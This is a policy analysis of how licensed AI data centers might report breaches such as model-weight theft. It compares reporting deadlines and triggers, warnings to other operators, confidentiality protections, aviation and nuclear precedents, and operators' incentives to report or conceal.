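| Occurrence | April 5, 9 a.m.: copying starts | Electric utilities, 1 hour | April 5, 10 a.m. |
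| Discovery | April 19, 9 a.m.: the engineer notices the transfer | India, 6 hours | April 19, 3 p.m. |
| Discovery | Same | Defense contractors, 72 hours | April 22, 9 a.m. |
| Discovery | Same | California, 15 days | May 4, 9 a.m. |
| Reasonable belief | April 20, 3 p.m.: staff conclude that someone probably took the weights | CIRCIA, 72 hours | April 23, 3 p.m. |
| Determination | April 22, 9 a.m.: managers formally decide that the incident is reportable | Banks, 36 hours | April 23, 9 p.m. |
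| Materiality | April 26: a board committee decides that investors would care | Listed companies, 4 business days | April 30 |

The bank deadline is half as long as CIRCIA's but expires six hours later. The bank regulators first proposed starting the clock when a bank believed in "good faith" that a serious incident had occurred. They dropped the phrase as too subjective, and the clock now starts when the bank determines that such an incident has occurred. They expect banks to decide within a reasonable time but set no limit, so a slow bank can delay its report considerably. One commenter wanted the 36 hours to start even later, after the bank had confirmed the incident and taken urgent measures to end the threat.

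Counting the reporting deadline from when an incident occurs works for a blackout, which a utility notices at once, but not for a hidden theft, because the deadline could pass weeks before anyone discovers it. Counting from when the operator reasonably believes a breach has occurred is fairer, but it gives those with poor logs more time, because they take longer to notice a breach.

Discovery is probably the best trigger for an AI facility, as long as the license defines it by facts that an inspector can check later. For an unexplained transfer, the clock could start when monitoring software or an employee first flags it as above the size limit. An operator could then investigate for as long as it liked without postponing its first call.

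### Could a fast report stop a theft?

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time in seconds to copy a one-terabyte model is 8 trillion divided by the connection speed in bits per second. The table also shows how much data could leave in 14 days and in 122 days.

| Outbound speed | Time to copy one terabyte | Terabytes in 14 days | Terabytes in 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | About 1,500 | About 13,000 |
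| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 15 | 132 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.15 | 1.3 |

Those two periods come from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and intruders who used one backdoor stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. These figures cover the time from break-in to detection, so some of these intruders may have spent months looking around before they copied anything. The figures also exclude intruders who have not been found.

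At 10 gigabits per second, the model would be gone before even a 15-minute deadline expired, even if somebody noticed the transfer as soon as it began. At 100 megabits per second, staff who noticed after two hours would have 20 hours left before the transfer finished. A call within one or six hours would arrive in time, but a report within 24 or 72 hours might not.

Staff who catch a theft in progress should cut the connection immediately, and no rule should make them wait for an official. The report becomes more useful once data has left the facility. A thief may first put the files on a rented server or in an online storage account, as a Google engineer did with chip designs. Investigators who hear within hours have a chance to freeze that copy before the thief moves it, but the chance is presumably much smaller after several days.

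Slowing the transfer of stolen weights could do more than speeding up the report. If a license capped traffic out of the servers that hold the weights at 1 megabit per second, an intruder caught after 14 days would have at most 15 percent of the model. A spy who stayed for 122 days could still take all of it with a month to spare. The developer would need an exception for moving its models between sites, and a thief might exploit it.

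Because discovery comes so late, old logs may matter more than a few hours' difference in the deadline. Kutscher warns that keeping logs for only 90 days leaves victims of the longest intrusions unable to see how the intruder got in. India requires companies to keep logs for 180 days. The US defense clause requires contractors to preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days after they report, but that can't recover logs already overwritten. To be able to trace a 400-day intrusion, an AI facility should probably keep its most important network logs for two years.

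An outsider may know of a breach before the operator does. In 52 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself. In the rest, it came from an outsider such as the police, a customer or the attacker. A license should therefore start the reporting period when a credible outsider warns the operator, as India's rule does.

### The case against early reports

Companies object that early reports are often wrong and take people away from responding to the breach. Both objections have some support. OpenAI's first email about the Medicare breach apparently misled Australian officials about stolen credentials. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites several industry representatives who complained that overlapping reports limit their time for incident response.

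Regulators usually require only a very short first notice. When banks complained that 36 hours was too little time to understand an incident, their regulators replied that the notice needs no analysis and has no required content or format. A bank can call or send an email. The regulators generally don't expect to take action against a bank that reports by mistake. They encourage banks that provide critical services to the rest of the industry to give notice the same day.

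The electricity form also leaves some fields for the final report. The Energy Department still estimates that each response takes 1.8 hours, longer than the one-hour deadline for an emergency alert, although the estimate may include later updates. The form warns that knowingly making a false statement on it is a crime, which gives lawyers a reason to read the draft even though the warning doesn't cover honest mistakes.

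Short notices answer most of the objection. To avoid misleading officials, the caller should separate what staff have confirmed from what they suspect and what they haven't checked. "No evidence that anyone took the weights" can mean that staff searched thoroughly or that nobody has looked yet, and officials would respond very differently to each.

Someone who isn't fixing the problem should make the report. A facility with thousands of expensive chips can afford to keep such a person on duty at all hours. That person also needs to have access to the reporting system set up before an emergency begins. Defense contractors, for example, must have an approved digital certificate to submit a report, and having to apply for one during an attack would delay the report.

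Under the illustrative grades in the previous section, the license could require a first notice within one hour of discovery for an emergency, 24 hours for a breach and 72 hours for a serious warning. A fuller report would follow three days after the first notice, and a final one within 60 days. Staff would still call the police immediately about a drone or a stranger at the fence.

### What each recipient can do

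The operator should usually first call the tenant whose model is at risk, because the tenant may be the only company that can replace the model's encryption keys or stop its own AI agents. The exception is when one of the tenant's employees or agents may be responsible. An operator that suspects an employee should call the government first, since a warning to the tenant might reach the thief.

The FBI can ask a storage company to preserve an account while agents seek a court order, and can search homes and seize servers. It can also help determine whether the intruder works for a foreign state, a question OpenAI decided for itself in 2023. The FBI is less useful when the urgent problem is technical, such as an intruder who still controls the cooling system.

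CISA is better placed to help with that and to warn others, but only if it has enough staff to read the reports and act on them. In September 2026 it still had hundreds of critical vacancies, which it was about to fill (Geller, 2026).

Intelligence agencies can look for a stolen model abroad and may recognize an intruder's methods from earlier attacks. They may be unable to tell the operator what they find, because that could expose a source. A separate duty for operators to report to these agencies is probably unnecessary, since the FBI or CISA can pass the report on within minutes.

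Allied governments need to know when the stolen copy passes through their territory, or when an attack from the facility hits someone there. They are more likely to act on a call from another government than on an email from a company they don't know. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to the US government, a call from US officials would probably have reached the right Australian official that day, which OpenAI's email did not.

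A multinational operator could also tell a rival government first. If the same intruder hit an American cloud company's sites in China and the United States, the company might have to tell Chinese authorities within four hours but could wait 72 hours to tell CISA. A US license could require the operator to notify the US government no later than it notifies any other. The NRC's cyber rule already does something similar by giving a plant four hours to notify the NRC after it reports certain events to another agency.

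### Why the licensing body may hear less

Of the possible recipients, only the licensing body can order the operator to repair a weakness, limit which models the facility stores, and inspect the site to check whether the first report was true. It would also notice if an operator repeatedly reported late.

An operator that might lose its license has a reason to say as little as possible. Suppose staff find a strange login that has a 5 percent chance of being a breach. Telling an agency that only offers help takes perhaps an hour. Telling the licensing body might lead to an inspection that uncovers unrelated violations, so the company's lawyers will look for a reason not to report. This incentive is probably weaker for an obvious disaster, because hiding it would be riskier than reporting it. It is strongest for ambiguous early signs, where reporting could prevent the most damage.

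The electricity industry offers weak evidence that companies disclose less when they are concerned about where the information will end up. US utilities filed only 16 reports in the first four years of the current cyber reporting standard for the power grid, and none met the standard's definition of a reportable incident, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Ampyx Cyber thinks this concern is part of the reason that some companies disclose only what they must. However, these reports go to CISA and an industry information center, not directly to a body that can shut a utility down. Narrow definitions could also explain the low number.

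CIRCIA is meant to reduce this fear by barring governments from regulating a company based on information they obtained only through its report to CISA. An AI license could use a similar division. A response desk at CISA would take the first call and immediately tell the licensing body that an event had occurred and how serious it seemed, but would not pass on the caller's guesses. The licensing body would get its own report three days later and could act on that.

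The bank regulators' approach is simpler, because banks report directly to the agencies that supervise them and those agencies promise leniency for mistaken notices. But the promise doesn't help a company whose correct report reveals that it broke the rules. For AI facilities, a separate response desk seems worth the extra trouble.

### One incident, several reports

A new license would add to many existing reporting duties. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office counted 48 from 27 agencies. The two counts may have used different methods, so the increase may not reflect real growth.

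No company has to comply with all 48. GAO found 15 of them in financial services but only seven in information technology, the category closest to AI facilities. Still, a listed cloud company with defense contracts could have to report one theft to the Defense Department, CISA and its investors. If the FRONTIER Act passed, its tenant might have to report the same theft to the Commerce Department. The facility license would require another report.

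GAO heard more about this on July 16, 2026, from a panel of six industry representatives. Some from financial services described reporting the same incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed rule, and to investors within four business days. Each rule defines an incident differently. GAO chose the participants from organizations that had commented on federal reporting rules, and it uses "a few" to mean one or two of them. The count of overlapping rules is reliable, but the evidence that they slow responses is mostly testimony from companies that want fewer rules.

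One remedy is to accept another agency's form. According to *Event Analysis & Reporting*, from the regional grid reliability body ReliabilityFirst, utilities can submit the Energy Department's form in place of one of the industry's own, and can also use it for reports under the grid's cyber standard. This is a small example, but it requires no new computer system or law.

Under CISA's draft rule, agreements with other regulators would let one report satisfy both agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The 2023 Homeland Security report also recommended common definitions, deadlines and rules for when the reporting clock starts. As of May 2026 the department had not reported what it had done about those recommendations, and an interagency forum meant to coordinate regulators had been inactive since late 2024. In March the national cyber director said the administration wanted to check whether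 incident reporting "makes sense to industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

The US Chamber of Commerce wants a single entry point for breach reports, like the one the European Commission has proposed. It has complained that the proposed rule for federal contractors would still have them report to a separate contact at each agency.

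A single portal would spare companies from entering the same information repeatedly, but it wouldn't fix the deadlines on its own. If five agencies still counted their deadlines from different events, a company would have to work out which deadline came first. A portal would also attract spies and might fail during a large attack, so it would need a staffed phone line as a backup.

A portal could also weaken CIRCIA's protection. CIRCIA bars agencies from using reports to regulate a company, but it exempts agencies that expressly let companies meet those agencies' reporting requirements by filing with CISA. If the licensing body accepted CISA's form as its own, it might therefore gain the right to use a frank first report against the operator. Congress could avoid this by protecting the first notice separately, whichever agencies received it.

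### Who should file

In a shared facility, each company may see only part of a break-in. Existing rules offer two main ways to get information about all the parts to the government.

Under the bank rule, a company that provides services to a bank must tell the bank as soon as possible about an incident that seriously disrupts those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. The bank then decides whether to notify its regulator. Norton Rose Fulbright, discussing the proposed version, notes that the provider doesn't have to judge whether the incident is serious enough, because it may not know how important its service is to the bank. The FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2023) requires the provider to notify the bank's designated contact or, if there isn't one, its chief executive and chief information officer.

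This would work well for an outage at an AI facility but badly for a theft. Copying a model needn't interrupt any service, so the provider might have no duty to tell its customer. The government also hears nothing until the customer decides to report.

The defense clause handles theft better. A subcontractor that discovers an incident reports it directly to the Defense Department, which automatically assigns the report a number. The subcontractor gives that number to the company that hired it, so officials can connect the two companies' reports. Sharing the number doesn't reveal what happened. Contractors must also make sure any outside cloud provider holding the protected information follows the same reporting requirements.

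An AI license should probably copy this arrangement and add the bank rule's requirement to warn customers directly. The first company to discover a reportable event would call the response desk, get an incident number and share it with the others. Each company would report only on what it controlled and could make its first call without waiting for the others.

Suppose a guard finds a cloned badge at 2 a.m. and the facility's owner reports it at 2:40. At 5 a.m. the cloud provider adds that someone connected a device to a storage server during the same visit. At 9 a.m. the tenant confirms that the server held an encrypted copy of its best model and that the keys were stored elsewhere. Officials would then have a single file on the incident that none of the three companies could have written alone.

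The license holder would still have to keep a list of contacts and report what it could see itself, such as a broken door, and it couldn't escape a penalty by blaming the tenant. But a license binds only the company that holds it, so the regulator would need some way to bind the tenants too. The defense clause requires contractors to put the same terms in their subcontracts. A facility license could likewise forbid the operator to rent capacity for frontier models to anyone who refused the reporting terms. A developer with more bargaining power than the operator might resist, so a legislature would do better to impose the duty on tenants directly.

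## How can other operators be warned without exposing the facility?

A more detailed warning is more useful to other operators but more dangerous for the facility that reported the breach. A general warning to watch for unusual logins is safe but helps almost no one. If the warning names the software, the version and the account an intruder used, operators can fix the vulnerability the same day, but attackers can exploit it at any facility that hasn't. The best compromise is probably to tell affected operators within hours how to protect themselves, without describing what happened in the breach. Leaving out the victim's name isn't enough, because the industry has so few companies that the others can often guess it.

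### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is an unrepaired weakness. If the maker of a remote-management program needs two weeks to write a fix, anyone who reads a detailed warning on the first day has two weeks to exploit the weakness. Suppose the warning goes to 50 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, perhaps because a foreign intelligence service has hacked their email. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. With five recipients, it is about 5 percent.

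A warning may also spoil an investigation. If the FBI is watching a rented server where a thief has stored a stolen model, a list of suspicious internet addresses that includes the server's could prompt the thief to move the copy. A description of the stolen files might also reveal the tenant's secrets, such as the size of an unreleased model or the fact that the tenant keeps its models in that building.

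An operator that others can identify from a warning may lose customers and attract copycat attacks, so it may report less next time. Officials can only pass on what operators tell them, so this loss of information could outweigh the benefit of any single warning.

### The case for warning widely

After an attack, the intruder already knows about the weakness, so secrecy mostly keeps other operators ignorant. The same intruder may be copying a second model elsewhere while officials debate the wording of a warning. Officials also rarely know everyone who uses a product, so a warning to a short list will miss some of the companies that need it.

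Aviation has an example of a warning that stayed inside one company. In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and crashed, killing all 92 people aboard.

Wider sharing might also have helped in July 2026. If Hugging Face had quickly given other AI companies the name of OpenAI's package server, OpenAI might have recognized it before July 20.

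Operators can usually protect themselves without the most sensitive details. For example, they can switch off remote maintenance logins without knowing whose facility had the breach, what the intruder took or where the FBI is looking. The decision is harder when the protective step itself reveals the weakness, as switching off those logins does. Officials should usually warn operators quickly if somebody is already exploiting the weakness. If an operator found it in a test and nobody seems to have used it, officials can wait for a fix before warning others.

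### What the law protects

CIRCIA limits how regulators can use the reports that companies make to CISA, and it exempts those reports from federal and state public records laws. Filing a report doesn't waive trade-secret protection. Nobody can use a report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in a lawsuit. That rule doesn't cover the underlying logs, so a tenant that sued over a stolen model could still demand them.

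CIRCIA also requires CISA to anonymize the victim when it shares information with other infrastructure operators or the public. The law sets no test for whether the anonymizing has worked, which matters when only a few facilities could be the victim.

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which Congress created in 2002 and CISA runs, covers information that companies volunteer about the security of critical infrastructure. It shields the information from public records requests, bars regulators from using it and generally keeps it out of civil lawsuits. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. The government may base warnings on it but has to protect the source. The program wouldn't cover a report required by a license, because that report isn't voluntary, but it could cover extra details an operator volunteered, such as a diagram that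 helped others check for the same flaw.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies warn each other directly by exchanging "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical information about attacks and weaknesses, without breaking antitrust law or being sued for it. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. A warning about a hacked cooling controller would qualify, but one about a forged badge or a drone probably wouldn't, because the act concerns threats to information systems.

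As of December 5, 2026, the act is in force until December 11. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) traces the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists on adding a provision about speech. By early November, the standoff had lasted more than a year, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

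Congress has already let the act lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The first lapse began in October 2025 and lasted about six weeks. Another lapse wouldn't make sharing illegal. Information shared earlier would stay protected, and the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But cautious lawyers would slow sharing down, and a company might hesitate to join a system whose legal protection Congress renews a few months at a time. A licensing law should therefore contain its own permanent protection for warnings, including warnings about physical attacks.

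### How warnings circulate

ISACs, the industry centers for passing on threat warnings, grew out of a 1998 presidential directive. A member reports what it has seen, and the center's staff check the report, remove the member's name if necessary and send it to the other members. The electricity industry's center belongs to the same organization that enforces the grid's reliability standards, but its staff may not pass members' information to the enforcement side. An AI licensing system would need much the same separation between a response desk and the licensing body.

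ISACs and governments mark warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share the information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the current version. The examples in the table are invented.

| Label | Who may have the information | Example at an AI facility |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it | The name of an employee under suspicion |
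| AMBER+STRICT | Their organization, for people who need to know | An unrepaired flaw in remote-management software |
| AMBER | Their organization and its clients, for people who need to know | A protective step that tenants must also take |
| GREEN | Their wider professional community | Traces of an intruder who attacks many companies |
| CLEAR | Anyone | An advisory on a flaw that has a fix |

The labels are a convention and have no legal force by themselves. They also control only who reads a warning, so if the text identifies the victim, a few rivals will learn who it was even under a strict label.

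ISAC staff can reduce that risk by sending bare technical indicators, such as the internet addresses an intruder used or digital fingerprints of malicious files. Other operators can search their logs for these automatically without learning anything about the break-in. However, an attacker can rent a new address in minutes, which makes the old one less useful as a warning. A description of the intruder's method, such as phoning the help desk to reset a maintenance password, stays useful for much longer but reveals more about the victim's defenses. Someone also has to check the indicators, since a server's name can identify a company, as OpenAI's did.

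Delaying the details gives the software's maker time to fix the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. In 2025 it also began naming the affected product, without describing the flaw, within about a week of telling the maker. With that notice, an operator can at least check whether it uses the product and have staff ready to install the fix.

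### The missing AI center, and what exists instead

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the national cyber director's office were to set it up. In February 2026, a senior CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center does not appear to have opened since.

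Warning other operators may not require a new organization. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's information sharing and analysis center (IT-ISAC), argues for using existing centers. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that approach, but it is a good one for data centers because most of the flaws that let intruders in will be in ordinary software, badge systems and cooling equipment, which operators in other industries also use. A small group for AI facilities inside an existing ISAC could handle the rest.

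AI developers have their own voluntary agreement to share information, which members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. It covers flaws in frontier models and their safeguards, threats of unauthorized access to or manipulation of models, and dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the companies in the pilot as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats or repairing their own systems.

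This agreement would cover an intruder's method of reaching stored weights, but probably not sabotaged cooling. The six members do not include specialist cloud companies, building owners or Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's evidence would not have reached OpenAI through this channel. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside it, starting with other frontier developers. The update credits the agreement with concrete security improvements but gives no count of warnings or examples of attacks they stopped. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found the details of how companies used the agreement unclear.

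The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can create a duty to report. This is a fair point about near misses, and a license could provide that sharing a near miss never makes it reportable. But a company shouldn't be able to avoid reporting a breach by telling its peers first.

Reporting a breach to a government does not automatically warn other operators. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. EU rules don't require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry. GovAI wants such sharing to be guaranteed, and it also wants trials of safe harbors for candid early reports.

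Several newer channels could help, but they may also leave operators unsure whom to tell. In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which AI developers and essential services share software vulnerabilities they find (*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, Claims Journal, 2026). *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes what appears to be the same program, called Gold Eagle, and reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help companies decide what to fix first. In August an alliance that includes Nvidia proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Muncaster, 2026). None of these channels is specifically meant to warn AI facilities about a breach at another one.

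### Why removing the victim's name fails

Suppose six companies operate licensed facilities and two of them use a particular cooling system. Hackers sabotage the system at one of the two, and officials send all six companies a warning that names the system but not the victim. Before the warning, an outsider who heard that some operator had a breach would have given each company a one-in-six chance of being the victim. The warning narrows the candidates to the two companies that use the system, each with a one-in-two chance.

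If only two companies use a system and one is breached, officials cannot usefully warn the other without revealing the victim. The other company knows that it wasn't breached, so it knows who was, unless it doesn't know that the system has only two customers. It is also the company that most needs the warning.

Two details that are harmless separately can together identify a company. If two of the six operators use a particular cooling system, three have facilities in the western United States, and location is unrelated to cooling system, the expected number that match both details is 6 × 2/6 × 3/6 = 1. Readers may also remember which operator's service went down on the day of the breach. If an uninvolved operator also fits the description, it could remove any remaining doubt by telling customers the warning wasn't about it.

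Officials can send the warning through the equipment's maker. If 400 hospitals, factories and ordinary data centers also use the same cooling system, the maker can send every customer the same notice without mentioning AI. The victim could then be any of about 400 customers instead of one of two. This is also the easiest way to reach customers that officials don't know about. It won't work for specialized software that only a few AI companies use.

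Officials can also tell operators what to do without explaining why, or hold a less urgent lesson until they can combine it with those from several other breaches. Inventing details to mislead readers would be a mistake, because operators would waste time on the wrong equipment and trust the next warning less.

Sometimes the recipients will work out who the victim was anyway. A license could limit the damage by forbidding operators to use a warning to win customers or trade shares, or to comment on the victim's identity. The Forum's limits on use are a model for this, but a license would let the government penalize violations. Each operator would still have to decide privately whether to trust a rival that knows about its breach.

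### How aviation protects people who report

In 1975, after the TWA crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration began a program for reporting mistakes and near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which doesn't regulate them, began running the program in 1976. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also treats the choice between a regulator and another agency as an important design decision.

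A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a detachable strip for contact details. Analysts can phone to ask questions. They then return the strip as proof of the report and keep no copy of the name. They remove dates and other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it.

A person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes on reports of those with the names attached.

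NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. But its method relies on a large pool of possible reporters, which makes one tired pilot among hundreds of thousands hard to identify. A 50-megawatt data center would be much easier to identify.

The system may suit the people who work at AI facilities better than the companies that run them. A technician who noticed colleagues sharing a maintenance password could tell an independent body, which would combine similar accounts from several facilities before issuing advice. Thousands of people work with these facilities' systems, so the body could realistically conceal who made a report. The exception for crimes would need careful drafting because almost every deliberate breach involves one. It should cover the person who committed the crime, but not a technician who left a door unlocked.

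### What nuclear operators share

The nuclear industry instead shares freely within a closed group. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it sent no clear warning. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

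The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Its staff screen events from all US plants and send every member an analysis of the important ones, with recommended changes. INPO teams later visit the plants to check whether they have acted on the recommendations.

INPO relies more on keeping its reports from outsiders than on hiding plants' identities from each other. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had sued for them, because INPO had provided them voluntarily and didn't normally publish them. An AI regulator could likewise receive an industry body's analyses without releasing them.

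Reactor performance has improved since then. US reactors produced a little over half of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90 percent since the early 2000s. Better maintenance, new owners and stricter regulation all contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from sharing. Sharing can also fail because operators and regulators don't act properly on the warnings they receive. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's review concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had not properly followed up on experience with such leaks elsewhere.

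AI companies have weaker reasons to be open with each other than the utilities that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had. Many of those utilities had local monopolies and didn't compete for customers, and they expected an accident at any plant to hurt them all. An AI company might gain customers after a rival's breach, although a bad enough theft could bring stricter rules for everyone. Security warnings are also riskier to share than safety lessons, because a description of an unrepaired weakness can help an attacker, while an account of a stuck valve doesn't make a reactor more dangerous.

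### When attackers go after the reports

In January 2024 a hacker got into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses, along with personal details of people the plants had submitted for vetting. The hacker installed a backdoor on a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same kind of device.

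CISA detected the intrusion on January 26. It had encrypted the files, and it found no evidence that the hacker had taken data, but it couldn't rule out unauthorized access. It warned the affected plants and people in June. The law behind the chemical security program had expired the previous July, so the agency was still holding sensitive files for a program it could no longer enforce.

The best protection is for the response desk to keep less information. Suppose ten AI facilities each send three detailed reports a year and the desk keeps everything for ten years. It would then hold 300 descriptions of how to attack an AI facility. If it deleted the technical details 90 days after each repair, and repairs took 30 days on average, it would hold about ten at any time (30 reports a year × 120/365). The desk could keep the cause and outcome for research, and the operator could keep the full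 account in its own log for inspectors.

The remaining information needs stronger security than CIRCIA requires. Under that law, CISA must protect reports to at least the government's "moderate" standard, which is meant for systems whose failure would do serious harm. The "high" standard seems more appropriate for a file on AI facilities. The desk should also store operators' names separately from the technical reports, on a system with no internet connection. Nuclear operators must handle Safeguards Information in much the same way. If somebody breaks in anyway, the agency should have to tell operators as quickly as it expects them to report.

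### An illustration: who learns what, and when

The sequence below is an illustration, not an existing rule or a proposal before any legislature. It uses the earlier hypothetical theft of model weights through a flaw in remote-management software. It assumes each license requires a current list of the facility's important software and equipment, so the response desk knows whom to call.

| Time since discovery | Recipient | What they learn |
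|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Response desk and tenant | Everything the operator knows, including names; the desk tells the licensing body only that a serious event has occurred |
| 2 hours | The software's maker | How the intruder got in, without the facility's or tenant's name |
| 4 hours | Security chiefs at other licensed facilities that use the software | The product and version, and an instruction to switch off remote maintenance logins |
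| 12 hours | Security chiefs at all licensed facilities | Internet addresses and file fingerprints to search for |
| 48 hours | Members of the relevant ISACs | The same traces, mixed with traces from unrelated attacks |
| When a fix is ready, or after 14 days at most | The public | An advisory from the software's maker, with no mention of AI or of a theft |
| 6 months or more | All licensed facilities | The causes and lessons, combined with those of at least three other breaches |

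Anyone who received the information in the first 12 hours would have to keep it inside their own organization, as under the AMBER+STRICT label. Before the case study went out, the operator and tenant could ask for changes to details that identified them, but they couldn't have the lesson removed.

The FBI could ask the desk to withhold the addresses and fingerprints for up to three days to protect an investigation. An official outside the investigation would have to approve any extension. This delay will often be unnecessary, because a thief whose transfer stops halfway already knows somebody has noticed. The FBI couldn't delay the four-hour instruction. If a second facility found the same intruder, the desk would immediately send the instruction and the traces to every licensed facility, even if that made the first victim easier to identify.

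## Will operators report, and does reporting improve security?

Operators will probably report breaches that someone else is likely to discover anyway, and will be tempted to hide the rest. Fines alone are unlikely to change this, because they would have to be enormous. Regular inspection, protection for employees who disclose breaches, and less burdensome reporting could all do more. Whether reporting improves security is much less certain. The most relevant statistical evidence concerns stolen consumer data and suggests a small benefit at best.

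### The operator's calculation

An operator that cares only about money will report a breach if:

cost of reporting < chance of being caught × penalty for hiding it

Suppose reporting a theft of model weights would cost an operator $50 million, mostly in lost tenants, and the government would discover one concealed theft in ten. The penalty for concealment would then have to exceed $500 million to make reporting cheaper on average. A fine of $1 million a day, like the FRONTIER Act's, would take 500 days to reach that amount.

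A daily fine can also discourage late reporting. If an operator stays silent for 100 days and then considers reporting, doing so would cost it $50 million plus a $100 million fine. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, staying silent is still cheaper on average unless the eventual penalty would exceed $1.5 billion. A license could fix this by sharply reducing the fine for an operator that reports late but before anyone else finds the breach.

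A license raises both the expected penalty for hiding a breach and the expected cost of reporting one. Inspectors can read logs and question staff, which makes discovery more likely, and the possibility of suspension adds to the penalty. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, a 50-megawatt facility with 40,000 of them earns about $1.9 million a day, so a suspension would cost nearly twice as much per day as the fine. But if the operator sees a 10 percent chance that an honest report will lead to a six-month suspension, the expected cost of reporting rises by about $35 million.

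| Invented situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 million | 10% | $500 million |
| The operator fears suspension if it reports | $85 million | 10% | $850 million |
| Inspections double the chance of discovery | $50 million | 20% | $250 million |
| Confidentiality means that fewer tenants leave | $20 million | 10% | $200 million |
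| Better inspections and confidentiality together | $20 million | 20% | $100 million |

Halving the cost of reporting does as much as doubling the chance of discovery, and may be easier.

*Audit Games* (2013) traces the reasoning behind the inequality to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. Real companies are less calculating than the inequality implies. Some managers will report because the law requires it, and others will hide a breach out of panic.

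### A model of mandatory reporting

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model two identical companies and a regulator. Each company chooses how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The results depend on four things:

- how easily a breach at one company spreads to the other
- how often a company fails to notice its own breach
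- how much reporting costs
- how well the authority turns reports into advice that protects others

In a model with two companies, a company that reports a breach helps the other company but not itself. If reporting costs anything and the regulator never checks, neither company reports, however large the sanction. The regulator therefore audits companies at random, and the model assumes that an audit always finds a hidden breach. If reporting costs *q* and the sanction is *S*, companies start to report when the chance of an audit reaches *q* / (*q* + *S*).

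If reporting costs a company $50 million and the chance of an audit is 10 percent, the sanction has to be $450 million. It is less than $500 million because a company that gets caught pays the sanction and also bears the disclosure costs it was trying to avoid.

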